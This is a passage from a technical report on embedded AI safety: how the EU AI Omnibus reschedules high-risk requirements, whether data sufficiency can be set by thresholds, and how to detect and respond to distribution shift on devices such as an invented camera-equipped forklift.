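The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Caroli explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) that legislators postponed them because the supporting technical standards were unfinished. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to its text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

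The Omnibus also moves machinery, including forklifts, to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Article 10 is not among the articles that still apply to such products, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which should apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

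| Device | Where its data requirements will come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift camera that brakes for people | Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk medical wearable | Article 10 | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that identifies people remotely by their faces | Article 10 | 2 December 2027 |
| Driver-assistance camera in a car | Vehicle legislation | None set by the Omnibus |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance system | Aviation legislation, which must take Article 10 into account | None set by the Omnibus |
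| Wristband that only recognises gestures for convenience | No high-risk data requirements | – |

For regulated products, the classification depends partly on whether the AI is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a safety function is one that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not count. A vibration sensor that schedules pump maintenance would probably not be a safety component, but one that shuts the pump down to protect workers could be. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body.

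A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. If retraining counts as a significant change, this exception could discourage providers from filling data gaps, because they would then have to bring the whole system into line with the Act.

Forklift makers still have duties before 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Voluntary methods such as AMLAS may therefore carry some weight in a dispute after an accident. Once harmonised standards under the AI Act are available, machinery makers can use them until the Machinery Regulation has its own.

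The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that manufacturers show how their data represent the intended patients and keep the test data independent of the training data.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case argument

None of the four main frameworks appears to set a general number for enough data.

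| Framework | Legal force | Number for enough data |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Voluntary | None; developers justify their own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | None that Abbaspour and colleagues cite; the 10,000 images are their own example |
| EASA guidance | Not law, but the agency's expected route to approval | None |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from the postponed dates | None; "sufficiently representative" |

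Abbaspour and colleagues want measurable dataset requirements that either pass or fail. Stefani and colleagues propose bands, from "excellent" to "fail", for how closely a dataset matches its target. Such thresholds are attractive because a reviewer can check them without being an expert in machine learning, and a supplier cannot negotiate them after a bad result. Safety arguments usually come from the company that wants to sell the product, and its engineers may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it is not. Waymo judged its own school-bus fix sufficient, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses.

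In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch give reasons to doubt that a fixed amount of data could ever be enough. In automated driving, nobody can list every combination of conditions, so there will always be a gap between the data and the operational design domain (ODD). Safety engineers therefore have to analyse the gap, reduce it and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Abrecht and colleagues note that the safety standard ISO 21448 already requires makers to show this for unknown scenarios.

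An experiment by EASA and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace shows that a threshold does not remove the need for judgement. Stefani and colleagues report that the team compared the durations of flight phases with their target distributions and passed or failed each dataset at a fixed significance level. The test could reject data that visibly matched the target. A different significance level could reverse the result, but the team would then have to judge which level to use and justify it.

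Thresholds for results are much more convincing than a universal minimum number of images. They would set a maximum miss rate for each serious hazard, a confidence level and a minimum number of independent encounters. A universal image count is hard to defend because it would be too high for an easy task and too low for a dangerous one, and suppliers could meet it by leaving a camera running. Forklifts are similar enough for a regulator or standards body to set the thresholds for all of them, which would also stop each maker from choosing a convenient target.

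Even then, somebody has to argue that the test conditions match the conditions of use. A regulator could require 3,000 encounters without a miss, and the forklift's makers could record all of them on dry floors, leaving its performance on wet floors untested.

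## Detecting distribution shift after release

Tests before release cannot include a condition nobody thought to record, such as the wet floor whose reflections made the hypothetical forklift brake. Once the trucks are in use, their makers can look for such conditions in two ways. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a single input is unlike the training data while the device runs, and it must finish within a fraction of a second for the truck to brake in time. A batch shift test compares many inputs, collected over hours or days, with earlier ones. This is too slow to stop a truck, but it can reveal changes too small to notice in one image, such as a lens that gets slightly hazier every week.

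### Scoring a single input

The cheapest warning sign is a low class score, which the model has already calculated. It isn't enough by itself, because a model can be confidently wrong, like the toy forklift model that was 99.94 per cent sure an occupied doorway was empty. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, therefore add information from the last 16 to 20 inputs. Their method measures how much the class scores, the model's internal features and the predicted class have changed over the last few steps. A fourth number measures low confidence:

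m = α(1 − C₁) + (1 − α)(1 − (C₁ − C₂))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the highest and second-highest class scores, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and a gesture detector scores left-right at 0.55 and circle at 0.40, then m is 0.65. If the other three classes scored 0.15 each instead, m would be 0.525, because no class would score close to left-right.

The method combines the four numbers into one risk score, using weights that the developers fit beforehand on labelled examples of normal and degraded inputs. Storing 16 steps, each with 64 features and 4 class scores, takes about 1 kilobyte at one byte per value. On benchmark images and speech, the score separated failures from correct answers with an AUC of up to 0.92. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

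The device gives no answer when an input's risk score is high compared with those of earlier inputs, and a controller keeps the long-run share of unanswered inputs within a set limit. This suits a gesture wristband but could be dangerous on a forklift. In a foggy month, the threshold would rise along with the risk scores, so the device might leave inputs unanswered hardly more often than in a clear month. A safety device needs a threshold fixed at the value its makers tested.

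The other common approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features normally vary together. For two features, each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation ρ, it is:

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two standardized vibration features on a pump normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading of (2, 2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 4.2, while a reading of (2, −2) has a D² of 80. Both readings are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second breaks the usual pattern because one feature is high while the other is low.

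In *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this on a microcontroller with an 84 MHz processor and 96 kilobytes of working memory to recognise faulty toy cars by their sound. A small network with fixed connections turned the sound into 64 numbers that retained some information about earlier sound, and the researchers estimated the normal pattern from 7,000 recordings of cars running properly.

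| | Distance method | Benchmark's reference network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on 248 test recordings | 0.869 | 0.860 |
| Time per input window | 0.32 ms | 24.5 ms |
| Storage | 24 KB | 270 KB |

A new window arrives every 32 milliseconds, so the distance method uses about 1 per cent of the available time. This figure excludes the conversion of sound into frequencies, which the researchers did on another computer.

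A detector with an AUC of 0.869 can still miss most faults when false alarms must be rare. If the scores of normal and faulty recordings followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 1 per cent false alarms would catch only about 23 per cent of the faulty recordings. *RAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, reports results more usefully by fixing the false-alarm rate at 0.5 per cent per episode and comparing how many failures each detector catches.

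### Unfamiliar images and missed people

How unfamiliar an image looks can be a poor guide to whether a detector will miss someone in it. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this on everyday photographs, in which their detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. They used several monitors to reject risky images, allowing each to reject 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Three of the monitors were standard out-of-distribution methods, which reject unfamiliar images. With these, the detector found 65.1 to 65.5 per cent of the people in the remaining images, hardly more than with no monitor. Most of the misses must have been in images that these methods treated as familiar.

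A monitor trained on examples of the detector's misses raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. Its lead was much smaller on images of rain, snow and fog, at 71.4 per cent compared with 67.3 to 68.3. On sketches it did worse than two of the three standard methods. It needs a second large network, so it wouldn't fit on a microcontroller.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried a lighter monitor for a car's lidar detector. The monitor summarises the detector's internal numbers over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in the area ahead. About 15 per cent of the 6,019 test frames contained a miss.

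| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among the other frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At two frames a second, even the first row means a false alarm every two or three seconds. Using four frames instead of one helped only slightly, as the last figure was 81.8 per cent with one frame. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so at least one detected with high confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a safety mechanism in itself. These figures seem to support that view.

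### False alarms in an eight-hour shift

Suppose the invented forklift camera checks for unfamiliar images once a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over an eight-hour shift, 28,800 checks produce about 288 false alarms. If each one stops the truck for ten seconds, the truck is idle for 48 minutes, and somebody will soon disconnect the camera. The rate has to be about 0.0035 per cent to limit false alarms to one per shift.

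Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images go undetected. Smoothing over time can improve this tradeoff. If the truck reacts only to three alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, the expected number of false reactions falls to 28,800 × 0.01³ per shift, or about one every 35 shifts.

In practice, false alarms are rarely independent, because an odd-looking pallet stays in view from one check to the next. If each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 288 alarms come in about 58 runs. Of these, 37 last at least three seconds, so the truck makes 37 needless stops per shift. Smoothing also delays each stop, because waiting for two more checks takes two seconds. A truck moving at 3 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. Ten checks a second would shorten the wait to 0.2 seconds, but checks so close together are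 even less independent.

False-alarm rates can also rise under drift, when a monitor is most needed. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that takes 2.18 milliseconds per call on one core of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer much more powerful than a microcontroller. In simulation, it raised a false alarm in 8 to 9 per cent of successful attempts at a task, close to its target. Under what the paper calls compound drift, the figure was 19 to 37 per cent. The researchers had only five calibration runs with real robots, too few to measure a false-alarm rate on them.

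### Comparing batches of field data

A two-sample test estimates how likely two batches are to differ by chance. Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, describe one that works as follows:

1. Train a model on older data to give each input a score for how typical it is.
2. Score the inputs in the previous batch and the new one.
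3. For every value x, calculate the share of scores up to x in each batch, F₁(x) and F₂(x), and add up the squared differences: T = ∫ (F₁(x) − F₂(x))² dx.
4. Mix the two batches, split them at random many times, and recalculate T for each split.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random splits with a T at least as large as the original) / (1 + the number of random splits). If p is at most 0.05, report a shift.

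Suppose four forklift images from yesterday score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four from today score 5, 6, 7 and 8. There are 70 ways to split eight scores into two groups of four, and only the original split and its mirror image separate the low scores completely from the high ones. The p-value is 2 / 70, or about 0.03, so the test detects a shift. With three images in each batch, the p-value could not fall below 2 / 20, or 0.1, so the test could not detect any shift, however large. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise found that detection generally improved as the batches grew.

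Marinova and colleagues simulated abrupt shifts by adding noise, fog, frost or brightness to standard image collections.

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | 755 | 997 |
| Shifts | 54 | 73 |
| Shifts detected | 39 (72%) | 51 (70%) |
| False alarms | 35 | 47 |

The test raised false alarms on 5 per cent of the batches without a shift, as expected with a limit of 0.05. Nearly half of all alarms were false. If 200 forklifts each ran such a test once a day, the makers would have to investigate about ten false alarms a day.

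The test also compares each batch only with the one before. If it misses a shift, later comparisons can't detect it because both batches come from the new conditions. A slow change could also go unnoticed for months because consecutive batches would differ only slightly. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference, such as recordings from the release trial, avoids both problems.

Marinova and colleagues ran their test on a nearby server because they assumed the device had too little memory. *RCCDA* (2025) argues that standard drift tests take too long on constrained devices, but that applies mainly to tests that run continuously. A test using a thousand random splits of 1,000 stored scores might take 20 million processor cycles, or a quarter of a second at 84 MHz, and the scores need only a few kilobytes. A truck could easily run such a test once a night while it charges. The splits should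 keep each encounter's images together, because neighbouring images are not independent.

A running total needs even less memory. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, stores one number S, adds a little evidence after each encounter and never lets the total fall below zero:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + w)

Suppose 5 per cent of familiar encounters exceed the limit for feature distance, and the makers want to notice a rise to 12 per cent. The evidence w is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is after the change. An encounter over the limit adds ln(0.12 / 0.05) = 0.88, and any other subtracts 0.08. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) gives the trade-off: the average time between false alarms is at least about e^h, while the delay in noticing a real change grows only in proportion to h. For a truck with 20 encounters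 a day, that means:

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Typical delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least 7 days | 7 days |
| 7 | At least 55 days | 9 days |
| 10 | At least 1,100 days | 13 days |

Four more days of delay make false alarms at least 20 times rarer under this guarantee, so a high threshold suits slow changes. The calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that the size of the change is known.

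### Coverage gaps in the detector

Makers usually choose and test a shift detector with examples of shifts, and those examples can have gaps too. In *Vmem-φ* (2026), a score for faults in event cameras, which record changes in brightness, separated several faults well but gave little useful evidence about others. In *SIDE* (2026), a detector recognised almost perfectly when a different temperature sensor replaced the original. The replacement stood outdoors and read about ten degrees warmer, and *SIDE* acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work with a more similar sensor.

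A badly set threshold can keep a detector from ever going off. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the workload of cloud computers, first set an alarm for errors more than one standard deviation (about 0.03) above average. The typical rise was only 0.005, so the alarm never went off. From outside, a detector that cannot go off looks the same as a working one when there is no shift. The forklift's makers can test their detector by putting a hazy film over the lens of a parked truck.

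Developers should also test the detector on each condition they excluded from the operational design domain (ODD). If the safety argument relies on the detector to recognise fog, they need enough real recordings of fog to show how often it does so. Even then, a detector that examines only the inputs will miss some concept shifts.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on how much time there is and how sure the makers are. A warning is the weakest response because it may come too late for the driver to act, as in some of the Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

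| Signal on the invented forklift | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One unfamiliar image | Save a short clip | Reviewers look at a sample of the clips |
| Several in a row | Slow to walking pace | Resume speed when the images look normal |
| Lens blocked | Stop and warn the driver | Clean the lens and check a reference image |
| Batch test reports a shift at one site | Review random recordings | Restrict the trucks if the cause could be dangerous |
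| Review shows that the camera misses too many people | Switch off the function or withdraw the trucks | Retrain, test and reinstall |

Switching off the function may itself create a risk if drivers rely on the brake, so the site needs lower speed limits from the same day.

A batch alarm can go off even when the camera works as well as before. If a warehouse replaces its brown pallets with blue ones, thousands of images will look unfamiliar, although the camera still finds everyone. According to the survey *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025), detectors that examine only the model's inputs raise many false alarms for this reason. In such cases, the makers need only update the reference data, and retraining would be a waste. They need labelled recordings to tell whether the camera has got worse.

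The device in the study by Marinova and colleagues sends back the images with the highest anomaly scores, at least 15 from each batch of 64. That makes sense for training, but it may never include images in which the model confidently missed a person. Disagreement between the model and the driver is a useful extra trigger, and *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) uses it to decide what to store. If a forklift driver brakes hard when the camera has reported nobody, the previous ten seconds of footage are worth keeping.

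Neither trigger gives a fair estimate of the miss rate, so the makers also need random clips. They can't sample encounters directly, because the camera doesn't register the people it misses. With 20 half-minute encounters in an eight-hour shift, a random ten-second clip has about a 3 per cent chance of showing a person. Collecting 300 encounters therefore takes about 11,000 clips, or 30 hours of video. If 200 trucks each send four clips a day, that takes 14 working days. A large model on a workstation can discard clips that clearly show an empty aisle, as long as people check some of the discarded clips.

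The clips are also much easier to transmit than the full recording. At ten images a second and 100 kilobytes per image, a truck's camera produces 28.8 gigabytes per shift, whereas four clips take 40 megabytes. But the clips show identifiable workers, so the makers should agree with the site in advance who may view them and when to delete them.

### Learning on the device or retraining centrally

A device that learned from its own field data would not have to send any images. In their survey, Pavan and colleagues group research projects by the kind of change they address, and find that the kind of change addressed depends heavily on the hardware.

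| Hardware | Working memory | Changes that the projects address |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest processors | 8–264 KB | Almost only a single change at installation |
| Standard microcontrollers | 60–512 KB | Single changes and repeated drift; one project adds new classes over time |
| Parallel low-power chips | 15 KB–64 MB | Single changes and new classes added over time |

The easiest case is a single change, where the device adapts once to its user or site and then stops learning. In *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse* (2026), for example, a microcontroller learned the normal power use of a small fridge without any labels, and a second board could use the resulting model without training. Adding new classes is harder because the device has to store old examples, or compressed versions of them, to avoid forgetting what it knew. For repeated drift, Pavan and colleagues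 found only one real application, sensor calibration.

They also found that research on learning methods has little in common with real deployments. Method papers mostly use standard image datasets and often simulate drift by degrading the images digitally, whereas the applications are mainly in speech, body signals, movement and sensor calibration. None of the applications uses the techniques developed to reduce the resources needed to train whole networks. Method papers also assume that labels are plentiful, and many leave stored examples out of their memory figures, although those examples can take up the most space. The experiment by Marinova and colleagues has some of the same weaknesses. The "anomaly" in one of their datasets was a photograph of a cat, and they assumed that correct labels would reach the server in time for training.

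Successful applications get labels in other ways. A user may supply a few examples of a new voice command, or a drone's flight controller may supply labels for its camera images. Some methods need no labels because they learn only what is normal. Angioli and colleagues suggest that their sound detector could keep updating its model of normal operation this way. This is dangerous for a safety function, because if a bearing wears out slowly enough, the device may learn to treat the noise as normal.

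Federated learning is a compromise in which devices train locally and send model updates instead of their recordings. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for small devices, including some without batteries. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested another version on 20 Raspberry Pi 4 computers and cut retraining time by up to 20 per cent compared with the least demanding alternative. Federated learning protects privacy better than sending images does, but the forklift's images would still need labels, and nobody is on board to supply them.

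The strongest reason for central retraining is that the makers have only one model to validate, in a single trial. If each of 200 trucks learned separately, there would be 200 different models, and repeating the trial of 1,050 encounters with crouching people for each model would take 210,000 encounters.

Even central updates have to be rare. In their first experiment, Marinova and colleagues updated the model 74 times in 755 batches and did almost as well as when they updated it after every batch. If each of those 74 updates needed a trial of 33 working days, like the forklift's, the trials would take 2,442 working days, or almost ten years at 250 working days a year. An update can also introduce a fault, as when one caused Waymo's cars to start passing stopped school buses.

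For a device that brakes for people, it makes sense to freeze the detector and allow learning only for small corrections within tested limits. For example, a pressure sensor might correct its own offset by up to 0.05 bar and signal that it needs replacing beyond that. When the forklift's makers release a new detector, they can install it on ten trucks first and keep the old version stored on each truck in case they have to switch back.
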